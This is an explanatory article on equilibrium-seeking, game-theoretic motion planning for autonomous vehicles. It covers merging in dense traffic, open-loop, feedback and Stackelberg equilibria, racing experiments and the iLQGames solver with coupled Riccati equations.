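# Equilibrium-Seeking Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Differential Games

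## Why a self-driving car would treat traffic as a game

Equilibrium-seeking planning decides how an autonomous vehicle should move among other road users. The vehicle's computer models the surrounding traffic as a differential game, in which several players control a shared state (everyone's position, heading and speed) that changes according to differential equations from control theory. Each player tries to minimize its own cost function. The computer then searches for what game theory calls a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one per player, in which no player can lower its cost by changing only its own plan. The vehicle follows its own plan from that set.

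The standard example is merging into dense traffic from a ramp that is about to end. Suppose the lane moves at a steady 10 metres per second with 4 metres between bumpers, and the merging car is 5 metres long. The car is too long for any gap, but people merge in these conditions every day by drawing level with a gap and edging over until somebody behind eases off. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (Isele, 2019) examines merges where the gap is shorter than the car, as cases where even accurate prediction will not produce a usable plan.

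### The planner that finds no gap

Accurate prediction is not enough for planning in traffic. The usual design first forecasts where the other road users will go, then plans a path around the forecast. Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021), in *ALGAMES*, call this predict-then-plan, and object that the planner treats the other cars as "immutable obstacles". In the merge above, a simple forecast has each car in the lane holding its speed, so the gap stays at 4 metres throughout the forecast and every path into the lane passes through a car. The merging car can only brake and wait on the ramp, which happened in 85% of the merges that Le Cleac'h and colleagues simulated with constant-speed forecasts. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem.

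The name comes from work on robots in crowds. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described the problem in 2010, and Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explained its cause at length. He argues that sharper forecasts would not solve it. They would shrink the regions where pedestrians might be, which in a standard forecast grow with every step into the future until they cover the floor of a busy room. But even with a perfect forecast of each person, the robot still freezes if the crowd takes the wrong shape. If a few people walk shoulder to shoulder, the robot swings wide around the whole row, even when they would have parted to let it through. In one run in a dining hall at Caltech, the robot's evasive path ended in a wall, while the people nearby were walking between one another.

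The robot's "perfect forecast" treats each person's path as already settled, but people change their paths in response to the robot. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) defines road users as interacting when they would have behaved differently had they not been heading for the same space at the same time. A forecast that ignores the merging car's own movement leaves out other drivers' responses to it, which a merging driver relies on.

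The freezing argument favours any planner that models other people's reactions, not only one based on game theory. Trautman's remedy was a statistical model that forecasts the robot and the people jointly. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) instead trains a merging policy by trial and error to exploit other drivers' willingness to slow down. A game adds a reason for the reactions. The other driver eases off because they would rather lose a little speed than have a near miss. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, present this as a way to do without prior assumptions about how one agent's decisions affect another's. That is fair up to a point, but I would not call the result assumption-free, because it replaces assumptions about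 where the other drivers will go with assumptions about what they want.

### Writing down the game for two cars

Take the merging car as player 1 and the nearest car in the lane as player 2. The simplest useful description of a car is a position $(p_x, p_y)$, a heading $\theta$ and a speed $v$. The joint state stacks these for both cars:

$$x = (p_{x,1},\, p_{y,1},\, \theta_1,\, v_1,\; p_{x,2},\, p_{y,2},\, \theta_2,\, v_2)$$

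so the whole situation is one point in an eight-dimensional space. Each player controls two quantities, a turning rate $\omega_i$ and an acceleration $a_i$, written together as $u_i = (\omega_i, a_i)$. The equations of motion are those of the unicycle model, where a dot means rate of change over time:

$$(\dot p_{x,i},\; \dot p_{y,i},\; \dot\theta_i,\; \dot v_i) = (v_i\cos\theta_i,\; v_i\sin\theta_i,\; \omega_i,\; a_i)$$

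In other words, the car moves in the direction it points, at its current speed, and the player sets how fast heading and speed change. The weakness of this model is that a unicycle can spin on the spot and a car cannot. The bicycle model repairs this with a fifth state variable, the front-wheel angle $\phi_i$, and a different turning equation:

$$\dot\theta_i = \frac{v_i \tan\phi_i}{L_i}, \qquad \dot\phi_i = \psi_i$$

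Here $L_i$ is the distance between the axles, and the player controls $\psi_i$, the rate at which the wheel angle changes. Unlike in the unicycle model, a stationary car cannot turn, and a long car turns more slowly than a short one at the same wheel angle. Le Cleac'h and colleagues use the unicycle model for cars, while Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use it for pedestrians and the bicycle model for cars. Either way, the equations can be written as $\dot x = f(t, x, u_1, u_2)$. Computers solve a discrete-time version, called a dynamic game.

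Nothing so far connects the two cars. Player 1's steering moves only player 1's car. The connection comes through the costs, which add up over a planning horizon of $T$ seconds:

$$J_i = \int_0^T g_i\big(t, x(t), u_1(t), u_2(t)\big)\,dt$$

The running cost $g_i$ is a weighted sum of penalties. With the terms that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use at an intersection, a reasonable choice for the merging car is

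$$g_1 = w_{\text{lane}}\, d(p_1)^2 + w_{\text{speed}}\,(v_1 - v_{\text{ref}})^2 + u_1^{\top} R\, u_1 + w_{\text{prox}} \max\big(0,\; d_{\text{prox}} - \lVert p_1 - p_2\rVert\big)^2$$

The distance $d(p_1)$ runs from the car to the centre of the lane it should end up in, so the car is penalised for as long as it stays on the ramp. The speed term penalises departures from a preferred speed $v_{\text{ref}}$, and its weight $w_{\text{speed}}$ is large for a driver in a hurry. The third term penalises effort, where $R$ is a matrix of weights and doubling an acceleration quadruples its penalty. The proximity term is zero until the cars come within $d_{\text{prox}}$ of each other, then grows with the square of how far inside that distance they are. Player 2 has a cost function of the same form, with its own lane, preferred speed and weights.

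Player 1 cannot minimise $J_1$ on its own because the proximity term contains $p_2$, which player 1 does not control. The term only penalises closeness, so if $w_{\text{prox}}$ is small, player 1's best plan may still pass uncomfortably close to the other car. Le Cleac'h and colleagues therefore add a hard constraint that circles drawn around the cars may not overlap. They solve for a generalized Nash equilibrium, in which the plans available to one car depend on the other's plan.

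### What counts as a solution

With a single player, the plan with the lowest cost is the answer. With two players there are two costs, and in general no pair of plans minimises both. Write $\gamma_i$ for player $i$'s strategy, which may be a fixed schedule of controls or a rule that reacts to the state. A pair $(\gamma_1^*, \gamma_2^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$J_1(\gamma_1^*, \gamma_2^*) \le J_1(\gamma_1, \gamma_2^*) \;\text{ for every } \gamma_1, \qquad J_2(\gamma_1^*, \gamma_2^*) \le J_2(\gamma_1^*, \gamma_2) \;\text{ for every } \gamma_2$$

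If the lane car sticks to its plan, the merging car cannot do better by changing its own, and vice versa.

In a toy example with invented numbers and no dynamics, two cars are 3 metres short of a comfortable spacing. Car $i$ gives way by $u_i$ metres, and its penalty is $u_i^2$ plus the square of the remaining shortfall, $(3 - u_1 - u_2)^2$. If car 1 predicts before it plans, and forecasts that car 2 will not give way, its best plan is to give way by 1.5 metres. Car 2's best reply is to give way by only 0.75 metres, which leaves car 1 with a penalty of about 2.8 and car 2 with about 1.1. In the Nash equilibrium, each car gives way by 1 metre and has a penalty of 2. When car 2 gives way by 1 metre, car 1's penalty is $u_1^2 + (2-u_1)^2$, which is lowest at $u_1 = 1$.

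Both cars could do better than the equilibrium. If each gave way by 1.2 metres, each would have a cost of 1.8. But when one car gives way by 1.2 metres, the other can lower its own cost further by giving way by only 0.9, so the better arrangement won't last unless something enforces it. Starr (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, warned readers against calling a Nash solution "optimal" because the players could almost always all lower their costs if they could trust one another.

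The toy example is a general-sum game, in which the players' interests can partly agree. Both cars benefit from removing the shortfall, and their interests conflict only over which one should move. In a zero-sum game the two costs add up to zero, so one player's loss is the other's gain, and Starr describes that case as a model of "total conflict". A zero-sum model of the merge would have the lane driver doing everything possible to raise the merging car's cost. That model is useful for proving that a manoeuvre is safe whatever the other driver does, but it describes commuters poorly, because they mostly want to get home without a collision.

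A self-driving car does not need to treat every encounter as a game. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, illustrate merging with a small table of rewards, where higher is better. Car A gets 2 for yielding if car B merges early and 5 if it merges late, compared with 1 and 3 for accelerating. Yielding is better in both cases, so with these rewards car A could choose its action without modelling car B. Lin and Tian note that such dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic. More often, the best action depends on what the other driver does, and that is when modelling the encounter as a game becomes useful.

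The Nash inequalities require that no player could do better with any other plan, but the proximity term makes it hard to search all the alternatives. The merging car can go in ahead of the lane car or behind it, and the plans in between drive into it. A solver that starts with a "behind" plan and improves it by small adjustments will find the best way of going behind and never compare it with going ahead. The result is at best a local equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing its plan slightly. A large change might still help, and a human driver in the lane is free to make one. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues call the search for a global equilibrium computationally intractable in general, and planners that have to run in traffic mostly look for local solutions.

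### Solving for everybody, driving one car

Le Cleac'h and colleagues assume that a single car computes trajectories for itself and all its neighbours, using a fairly good estimate of the neighbours' objective functions. The other drivers do not solve the game themselves. The car executes only its own trajectory and uses the others as its forecast of the traffic. Unlike in predict-then-plan, the forecast and the plan come from the same calculation.

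People will not follow the trajectories the car has computed for them, so it has to keep recomputing. In receding-horizon planning, also called model predictive control, the car plans some seconds ahead, executes the first moment of the plan, observes where everyone is and solves again. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which had to cross a room where two people were walking. The robot planned 10 seconds ahead and replanned every quarter of a second. When one person made a sharp right turn that the robot had not predicted, its next plans kept it to the right of its earlier path and then turned it left, so that it stayed clear of both people.

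Frequent replanning quickly corrects a wrong forecast of another car's position, but it does much less to correct a wrong assumption about what the driver wants. If the game models the driver in the lane as strongly wanting to avoid a collision, and the actual driver is looking at a phone, every new plan starts from the same mistake. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues acknowledge a mild form of this problem. Because their game models everyone as wanting to avoid collisions, its plans may be less cautious than an ordinary planner's.

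### From pursuit games to traffic

Differential game theory is much older than self-driving cars. Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close military ties, wrote a report called *Games of Pursuit* in 1951. The *Brief Biography* from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, lists both this report and a 1953 paper that applied differential games to planning steel production. Isaacs worked on the formal definition in *Differential Games II* (1954), and his book *Differential Games* followed in 1965. The book's best-known problem is the homicidal chauffeur, in which a fast car with a wide turning circle chases a slow pedestrian who can change direction at will. The question is when the driver can force a hit and when the pedestrian can dodge forever. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) also covers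 the "Two Cars" variant, in which pursuer and evader both drive and neither can turn tighter than a minimum radius.

These games were zero-sum, as chases are. Alan Starr's report, written at Harvard, criticized that restriction because it leaves out mutual interest, which matters in most real competition. Starr and Yu-Chi Ho published the general-sum theory in two journal papers in 1969, and Starr knew of no others on the subject. The examples were advertising, dividend policy, wage negotiations and international trade, not traffic. Still, the two-car game above is almost the same as Starr's, with one state equation and a separate integral cost for each player. Starr also assumed that every player knows the others' costs, and left for future research the case where players must deduce them by watching the game, as a car among strangers always must.

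All this required too much computation to use on the road. Isaacs's method leads to a partial differential equation whose solution gives the value of the game at every possible state. On a grid with 50 points per dimension, the eight-dimensional state of two cars needs $50^8$ points, about 39 trillion. *Autonomous Racing with AutoRally Vehicles and Differential Games* (2017), which describes a project that raced an autonomous vehicle against a human driver, sets the equation aside as impractical for this reason. By then, roboticists had begun to look for methods that needed less computation. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published a planner in 2016 that took account of a car's effects on human drivers, and Jaime Fisac and colleagues followed in 2019 with one that solved a coarse version of the game and used the result in a finer planner.

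In June 2019, *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* described game-theoretic methods as generally requiring too much computation to run online with more than two traffic participants. The same year, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues solved a game between two cars and a pedestrian at an intersection, with a 14-dimensional state, in under a quarter of a second on a laptop. They searched only near one trajectory at a time instead of computing a value for every state.

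## What each vehicle is assumed to know, and who commits first

The Nash inequalities apply both to fixed schedules of controls and to rules that react to the state, but the choice between the two changes how the merging car drives. The merging car cannot influence a lane driver who follows a fixed schedule, but it can plan around how a lane driver who follows a rule will respond to its movements.

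An open-loop strategy is a sequence of controls, $u^i_0, \dots, u^i_{K-1}$, which player $i$ fixes at the start after seeing only the initial state. In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, each player's sequence is the best reply to the other players' sequences. A feedback strategy is a rule $\gamma^i_k(x_k)$ that gives the control at step $k$ for every possible state. A feedback Nash equilibrium also requires the rules to form an equilibrium for the rest of the game from every state at every step. *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria* (Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) defines it backwards from the last step, where the players face a one-step game. One step earlier, each player adds the value of that final game to its immediate cost, and the players again look for an equilibrium.

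In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the players are not symmetric. The leader commits first, anticipating that the follower will see the commitment and respond optimally. The commitment can cover a whole trajectory or only the next step.

For a single vehicle, the open-loop and feedback solutions produce the same trajectory if nothing unexpected happens. In a general-sum game they usually differ even then, as Rowold, Langmann and colleagues (2024) note in *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames*.

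### One gap, closed in different ways

Take again the two cars that are short of a comfortable spacing, with the shortfall rescaled from 3 metres to 1. Car 1 contributes $a$, then car 2 contributes $b$, and $s = 1 - a - b$ remains. The costs are

$$J_1 = a^2 + s^2, \qquad J_2 = b^2 + s^2$$

In the open-loop game, each car treats the other's contribution as fixed. Car 1's cost is lowest where $a = s$, and car 2's where $b = s$. Since $a + b + s = 1$, all three equal 1/3. Each car's cost is then 2/9, or about 0.22.

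To find the feedback solution, start with car 2, which moves last and sees what car 1 has left undone. With $1-a$ remaining, car 2's cheapest reply is to cover half of it, so its rule is $b = (1-a)/2$. The other half remains as $s$. Car 1 can work this out in advance, which turns its cost into

$$J_1 = a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{4}$$

Car 1's cost is lowest at $a = 1/5$. Car 2 then contributes 2/5, and 2/5 of the shortfall remains. Car 1 contributes less than in the open-loop game because car 2 will make up half of whatever car 1 leaves. If car 1 cut its contribution from 1/3 to 1/5 in the open-loop game, its cost would rise to about 0.26, because car 2's contribution would stay at 1/3. When car 1 moves first, the same cut lowers its cost to 0.20. Car 2 would benefit from a believable threat to contribute less, but once car 1 has moved, contributing 2/5 minimizes car 2's cost.

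| Solution | $a$ | $b$ | Remainder $s$ | Cost to car 1 | Cost to car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop Nash | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Feedback Nash | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Stackelberg, car 1 leading | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The Stackelberg row matches the feedback row because the cars take turns. Car 1 moves first and car 2 can see that move, so car 1 is a leader. If both cars moved once, at the same time, neither could respond to the other's move, and the feedback solution would return to 1/3 each. Real cars steer simultaneously and continuously, so the modeler has to decide whether one driver sees the other's current action before choosing.

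When car 1 moves first, it gains 0.02 and car 2 loses about 0.10. The cars also end up closer together than in the open-loop solution.

The leader still contributes in this example because the remaining shortfall appears in its own cost. If the costs were only $a^2$ and $b^2$, and a hard constraint required the cars to close the gap completely, the leader would contribute nothing and the follower would have to close the whole gap. Le Cleac'h and colleagues raise this objection to planning with open-loop Stackelberg equilibria. If each player's cost depends only on its own trajectory, and avoiding a collision is a constraint, the leader can ignore the constraint and leave the follower to satisfy it. In their illustration, a slow leader cuts in front of a fast follower, and they observe that the leader has the "right of way" in every situation.

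They prefer Nash equilibria, which treat the players alike, and report that these give more natural behaviour in open-loop planning. But in the toy game, with a hard constraint and simultaneous choices, every split that closes the gap is a generalized Nash equilibrium, including the one where car 1 does nothing. A later section covers how to choose among these equilibria. The objection is also weaker if the leader's own cost rises when the cars are close, or if the leader commits only a moment ahead. The planners described next have one or both of these features.

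### Planning through the other driver's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, made the autonomous car the leader. They gave the human driver a reward function, learned from demonstrations, and assumed that the driver would respond optimally to the car's plan. Write $\mathbf{u}_R$ for the robot car's controls over the planning horizon and $\mathbf{u}_H$ for the human's. The planner solves one optimization inside another:

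$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)\big), \qquad \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H\big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H\big)$$

The computer improves $\mathbf{u}_R$ step by step, so it needs to know how the robot's reward changes with the robot's controls. There is a direct effect and an effect through the human's response. In the toy game, where players minimise costs, the corresponding derivative is

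$$\frac{dJ_1}{da} = \frac{\partial J_1}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial J_1}{\partial b}\,\frac{db}{da} = (2a - 2s) + (-2s)\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 2a - s$$

Setting this to zero gives $a = s/2$, which yields the leader's solution of 1/5. Without the second term, which represents one driver's influence on the other, the result is $a = s$, the open-loop Nash condition. At the human's optimum, the derivative of the human's reward is zero. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, differentiate that condition to obtain the human's response directly, so the computer does not have to re-solve the human's problem for every small change in the plan. For car 2, the same step gives $4\,db + 2\,da = 0$, hence the $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ above.

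A car that models how people will respond to it drives differently from one that treats them as moving obstacles. In a lane change shown in a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, the car that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind, while the car that models a response merges ahead and relies on the human to brake. Their planner also produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and it backed up slightly at an intersection so that the human would go first.

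The model's weak point is its assumption that the driver knows the robot's entire plan in advance and adapts to it as if it could not change. This is a fair approximation over half a second, because the driver can already see most of how the car will move in that time. Over several seconds, the driver would have to know plans that the car's motion does not yet reveal. The assumption that the robot commits to its plan is also doubtful, because a car that replans many times a second is free to abandon it.

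### A coarse game to guide a fine planner

In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) still made the car the leader, but had it commit to only one action at a time. At each step, the human sees only the car's current action and responds to it. The human's rule for later steps depends on the states that actually arise. This is a feedback Stackelberg game, which a computer can solve by working backwards over a grid of states if the grid is small.

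The coarse game is small because it leaves out detail. For a straight two-lane highway, it keeps only the distance between the two cars along the road, their difference in speed and the autonomous car's position across the road, which takes about 74,000 grid points. A second version adds the human-driven car's position across the road and uses about 227,000. The coarse game covers the next 5 seconds in half-second steps. It allows for human error by making the probability that the driver picks an action rise exponentially with how good that action is for the driver, so the driver usually chooses well but sometimes chooses poorly.

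The car never drives the coarse solution. A second planner, with a detailed model of the car's dynamics, optimizes only the next half second in steps of a tenth. At the end of that half second it adds the coarse game's value for the state it has reached:

$$R_A = r_A^0 + r_A^1 + \dots + r_A^M + V_A\big(g(x^M)\big)$$

Here $r_A^t$ is the autonomous car's reward at step $t$ of the short plan, which ends at step $M$ in state $x^M$. The function $g$ converts the detailed state into the coarse one, and $V_A$ is read from a precomputed table. The short plan therefore favours positions from which the next few seconds of interaction should go well.

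Fisac and colleagues compared this combined planner with the half-second planner alone in simulation. When the car started behind a human in the other lane and the goal was to get in front, the half-second planner passed the human but never moved over, while the combined planner completed the merge. When the car started behind the human in the same lane, the half-second planner accelerated, braked and stayed behind. The combined planner changed lanes, overtook and moved back. With the larger grid, it first drove up close behind the human, because the game predicted that the human might move aside, and overtook in the other lane if the human did not.

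The tailgating reflects the reward function, which included a preference for being ahead of the human. Fisac and colleagues simulated the human driver with a short-horizon optimizer that correctly predicted the car's next half second. The results therefore show that the planner can exploit a driver roughly like the one it models, but not how real drivers would react to being tailgated.

### What replanning recovers

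Most planners compute open-loop solutions, because those are easier to find, and then solve again a fraction of a second later. Le Cleac'h and colleagues describe the result as a policy that is closed-loop in the sense of model predictive control. The car reacts to what happens, but it is an open question whether its plans account for how others will react.

The toy game shows how open-loop replanning differs from feedback play. Suppose both cars replan open-loop at every move. Car 1 solves the game and contributes $a = 1/3$. Car 2 then solves the remaining game, with 2/3 to go, and contributes 1/3, just as it would have without replanning. Car 1 never finds the feedback solution, in which it contributes 1/5. If car 1 instead stalls and contributes nothing, car 2 gives 1/2 if it replans and 1/3 if it keeps to its original schedule. Replanning corrects for surprises after they happen, but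 car 1 still treats car 2's future as settled when it chooses its own move.

Fisac and colleagues found the same limit in a richer setting. To test whether their coarse game helped only by extending the horizon, they gave the short-sighted planner a horizon of 2 seconds instead of half a second and started its search from several different manoeuvres. It became too slow for real-time use and still failed to overtake. They then simulated a human who held a constant 24 metres per second. The car braked abruptly to avoid hitting her and stayed behind. At every step it predicted that she would accelerate as hard as she could for the next second, and it did not revise this prediction when she held her speed.

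Rowold and colleagues compared the two equilibria with every car replanning throughout the race. On a straight race track, a leading car with a top speed of 30 metres per second started 50 metres ahead of a rival doing 40. Each car's objective rewarded making progress and holding the other back, and penalised coming close. Each car used one of three planners: predict-then-plan with a constant-speed forecast, open-loop Nash, or feedback Nash. The next section explains how they computed the equilibria. Each pairing raced 260 times from random positions across the track. In a second set of races, the rival's collision penalty was ten times the leader's, and the leader's game accounted for this. The table gives the results against a predict-then-plan rival. A longer overtaking time means the leader defended better.

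| Leading car's planner | Overtaking time, equal penalties | Collisions | Overtaking time, rival's penalty ×10 | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-plan | 8.2 s | 10.8% | 9.3 s | 12.7% |
| Open-loop Nash | 8.6 s | 0.4% | 10.9 s | 0.4% |
| Feedback Nash | 8.8 s | 0.4% | 14.4 s | 6.7% |

With equal penalties, it hardly matters which equilibrium the leader uses. With a cautious rival, the open-loop leader tends to give way a little, while the feedback leader sometimes moves across and blocks, forcing the rival to brake. Both leaders replanned constantly, so replanning does not explain the gap between 10.9 and 14.4 seconds. The gap comes from a minority of starting positions, because in most races the rival got past in about 8 seconds whatever the leader did. Blocking also brought the collision rate back up to 6.7%, probably because the feedback plan relies on the rival reacting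 promptly, and the rival's constant-speed forecast delays that reaction.

Two cars with the same kind of equilibrium planner never collided. When an open-loop leader raced a feedback rival with equal penalties, they collided in 10.6% of races, about as often as two predict-then-plan cars. Each car knew the other's costs exactly, and the two differed only in how they assumed the other would respond. A feedback leader and an open-loop rival collided in 1.9% of races. With the cautious rival, both mismatches made little difference. Rowold and colleagues do not recommend either equilibrium for racing in general, and they found no consistent advantage in feedback for the car behind.

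Replanning an open-loop game is therefore a reasonable way to save computation when the horizon is short or the cars affect each other weakly. It falls short when a manoeuvre depends on provoking a reaction, such as blocking or squeezing into a gap. Laine and colleagues make this point theoretically, saying that open-loop solutions limit what a plan can express, but they also note that good numerical methods for feedback equilibria exist only in simple cases.

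### Relying on another driver's caution

In each of these equilibria, a planner benefits when its opponent is careful. A Nash equilibrium is symmetric in form, but it does not protect the driver who cares most about avoiding a crash. Suppose car 2 in the toy game cares ten times as much about the remaining shortfall, so that its cost is $b^2 + 10s^2$. Car 1's contribution then falls from 1/3 to 1/12 in the open-loop equilibrium. In the feedback equilibrium it falls from 1/5 to 1/122, and car 2 makes nearly all of the total contribution. Rowold and colleagues saw the same effect on the track. As they raised the rival's collision penalty by factors of 10 and 100, an open-loop leader swerved less and less to make room, until it barely moved.

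The best argument for using this influence is that drivers already use it whenever they merge into dense traffic. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, found that planning around human responses was more efficient than treating people as moving obstacles to avoid, which makes a car defensive and hard for others to read. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the resulting behaviour as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". The car can also use its influence to help others, for example by backing up to let someone else cross first.

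The safety claim depends on the model of the human. In *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019) searched for small deviations from a driver's learned reward function that would make the plan fail, and found them in simulation. In their motivating example, the car changes lanes because its model predicts that the neighbouring driver will leave room, but that driver takes a slightly different path and the cars collide.

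Fisac and colleagues found the problem by accident. When they added the influence term to their short-range planner, the car tried to merge before it had finished passing the human, and the two collided. The plan relied on the human making way early, which the simulated human did not do. Without the term, the car drove less aggressively and each plan took much less computation. Lowering the car's confidence in its model of the human also made it drive less aggressively. When they cut the confidence parameter, which governs how reliably the driver picks good actions, from 1 to below 0.3, the car stopped overtaking and stayed behind.

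A car could check how a driver responds before relying on it. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh and colleagues had the car nudge towards the human's lane, or brake lightly in front of the human, to find out whether the driver was paying attention. An attentive driver slows down or speeds up, while a distracted one may not react. They tested this on people in a driving simulator, distracting some of them with phones. The car identified the driver's state more accurately this way than by watching alone. Nudging imposes slightly on the driver and is riskiest when the driver is distracted, so the planner kept a collision-avoidance term while probing. Sadigh and colleagues left open how willing people would be to have cars test them.

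Even with a perfect model of the human there is a question of fairness. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that planners based on games had begun to cut people off and to inch into intersections to go first. A cautious planner never exposed the selfishness of its cost function, because it always kept out of the way. A planner that can predict reactions puts much more weight on getting that function right. They added a courtesy term, the increase in the other driver's cost compared with some baseline:

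$$C_R = C_R^{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

The robot is penalized for making the human worse off than the baseline but not rewarded for making the human better off. In the toy game where the leader did nothing, if the baseline is that car 1 is absent, car 1's cost becomes $a^2 + \lambda b^2$. Its best contribution is then $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is zero for a selfish car ($\lambda = 0$) and one half when $\lambda = 1$.

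In simulated lane changes, Sun and colleagues found that a larger $\lambda$ made the car leave a bigger gap when merging in front of the human, or merge behind if the human was driving faster. Adding courtesy also brought predicted trajectories closer to those of real drivers in NGSIM, a public dataset of recorded traffic, which suggests that people do not take full advantage of other drivers' caution.

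The choice of baseline depends on a judgement about what drivers owe each other. Sun and colleagues simulated a human turning right into the path of a robot car that was going straight. If the baseline is a road without the robot, or a robot that does everything it can to help, the courteous car slows down and lets the human turn first. If the baseline is a robot that keeps its speed, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the equally courteous car drives through.

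## Solving the game by repeated linear-quadratic approximation

Both equilibrium planners in those races ran on iLQGames, the algorithm that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues published in 2019. The original traffic game is far too large to solve directly, so iLQGames solves a simpler game that approximates it near one trajectory, adjusts the trajectory slightly, and repeats the process.

### Why the exact game is out of reach

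In an exact feedback solution, each player has a value function $V_i(t,x)$, the cost that player $i$ still has to pay from state $x$ at time $t$ if everybody plays the equilibrium. The general-sum theory that Starr and Ho worked out gives one Hamilton-Jacobi equation per player:

$$-\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial t} = \min_{u_i}\Big[\,g_i(t,x,u_i,u_{-i}^*) + \nabla_x V_i^{\top} f(t,x,u_i,u_{-i}^*)\Big], \qquad V_i(T,x) = 0$$

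At each instant, player $i$ weighs its running cost against the effect of its control on its future cost. Player $i$'s equation contains the other players' best controls, $u_{-i}^*$, which come from those players' equations, so a computer has to solve all the equations together at every state.

The intersection game with two cars and a pedestrian has 14 state variables, five for each car and four for the pedestrian. A grid with 20 points per variable has $20^{14}$ points, or about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$. Storing one number per point, for one player at one instant, would take about 13 million terabytes. That grid would still be too coarse for driving, because its points would be about a car length apart over 100 metres of road. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which control theorists call the curse of dimensionality.

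Some methods avoid the grid by following individual trajectories through the equation, but they work only for special kinds of systems. Extending them to wide classes of problems is extremely difficult even for two-player zero-sum games, according to *Perspectives on characteristics based curse-of-dimensionality-free numerical approaches for solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (2017).

Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even in a one-shot game where two players each pick an action from a finite list. Computer scientists proved in the mid-2000s that this problem is PPAD-complete, so a fast general method for it would also solve a whole family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Computing a feedback equilibrium in traffic by backward recursion means solving a one-shot game, with continuous actions, for every state at every time step. Di and Lamperski (2020), in *First-Order Algorithms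 for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games*, call this recursion intractable in general and give one exception, games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

### Two players, two steps

In a linear-quadratic game, the next state is linear in the current state and the controls, and every cost is quadratic. The value functions are then also quadratic, so one symmetric matrix per player replaces the grid. With 14 state variables, that matrix has 105 distinct entries.

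For a small example, let $x$ be the amount by which two cars miss their comfortable spacing. Both cars adjust at the same time, and they do so twice:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_{1,k} + u_{2,k}, \qquad J_i = u_{i,0}^2 + u_{i,1}^2 + x_2^2$$

The solution starts at the last step. Player 1 minimises $u_1^2 + (x + u_1 + u_2)^2$, which requires $u_1 = -(x + u_1 + u_2)$, and player 2's condition has the same form. Solving the two conditions together gives $u_1 = u_2 = -x/3$, so each car removes a third of the shortfall and a third remains. The factor 1/3 is the gain, the number that multiplies the state in each player's rule. Each player's cost from this point on is $(\tfrac19 + \tfrac19)x^2 = \tfrac29 x^2$.

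At the first step, $\tfrac29 x^2$ replaces the final cost. Each player minimises $u_i^2 + \tfrac29 (x + u_1 + u_2)^2$, and the same algebra gives $u_i = -\tfrac{2}{13}x$.

If the cars start 1 metre short and use feedback rules, each gives way by 0.15 metres and then by 0.23, which leaves them 0.23 metres short at a cost of 0.130 each. In the open-loop equilibrium, each would give way by 0.2 metres both times, at a cost of 0.120. With feedback rules, both cars give way less at first, as car 1 did in the turn-taking game.

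The computer has to solve the players' conditions together. If each car planned the last step as though the other would do nothing, each would remove half the shortfall. The whole gap would close, and each car would pay $\tfrac14 x^2$ instead of $\tfrac29 x^2$. With matrices in place of numbers, the conditions at one time step are

$$\big(R_{ii} + B_i^{\top} Z_i B_i\big) P_i + B_i^{\top} Z_i \sum_{j \ne i} B_j P_j = B_i^{\top} Z_i A \quad \text{for every player } i$$

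Here $A$ and $B_j$ describe the linear dynamics, and $R_{ij}$ is the weight that player $i$'s cost puts on player $j$'s effort. $P_i$ is player $i$'s gain and $Z_i$ is the matrix of its value function at the following step. In the example's last step, the conditions read $2P_1 + P_2 = 1$ and $P_1 + 2P_2 = 1$. A second equation then carries the value function back one step, where $Q_i$ is player $i$'s cost on the state:

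$$Z_i^{\text{new}} = Q_i + \sum_j P_j^{\top} R_{ij} P_j + F^{\top} Z_i F, \qquad F = A - \sum_j B_j P_j$$

These are the coupled Riccati equations. With one player, the sum over other players disappears and they become the standard recursion of optimal control.

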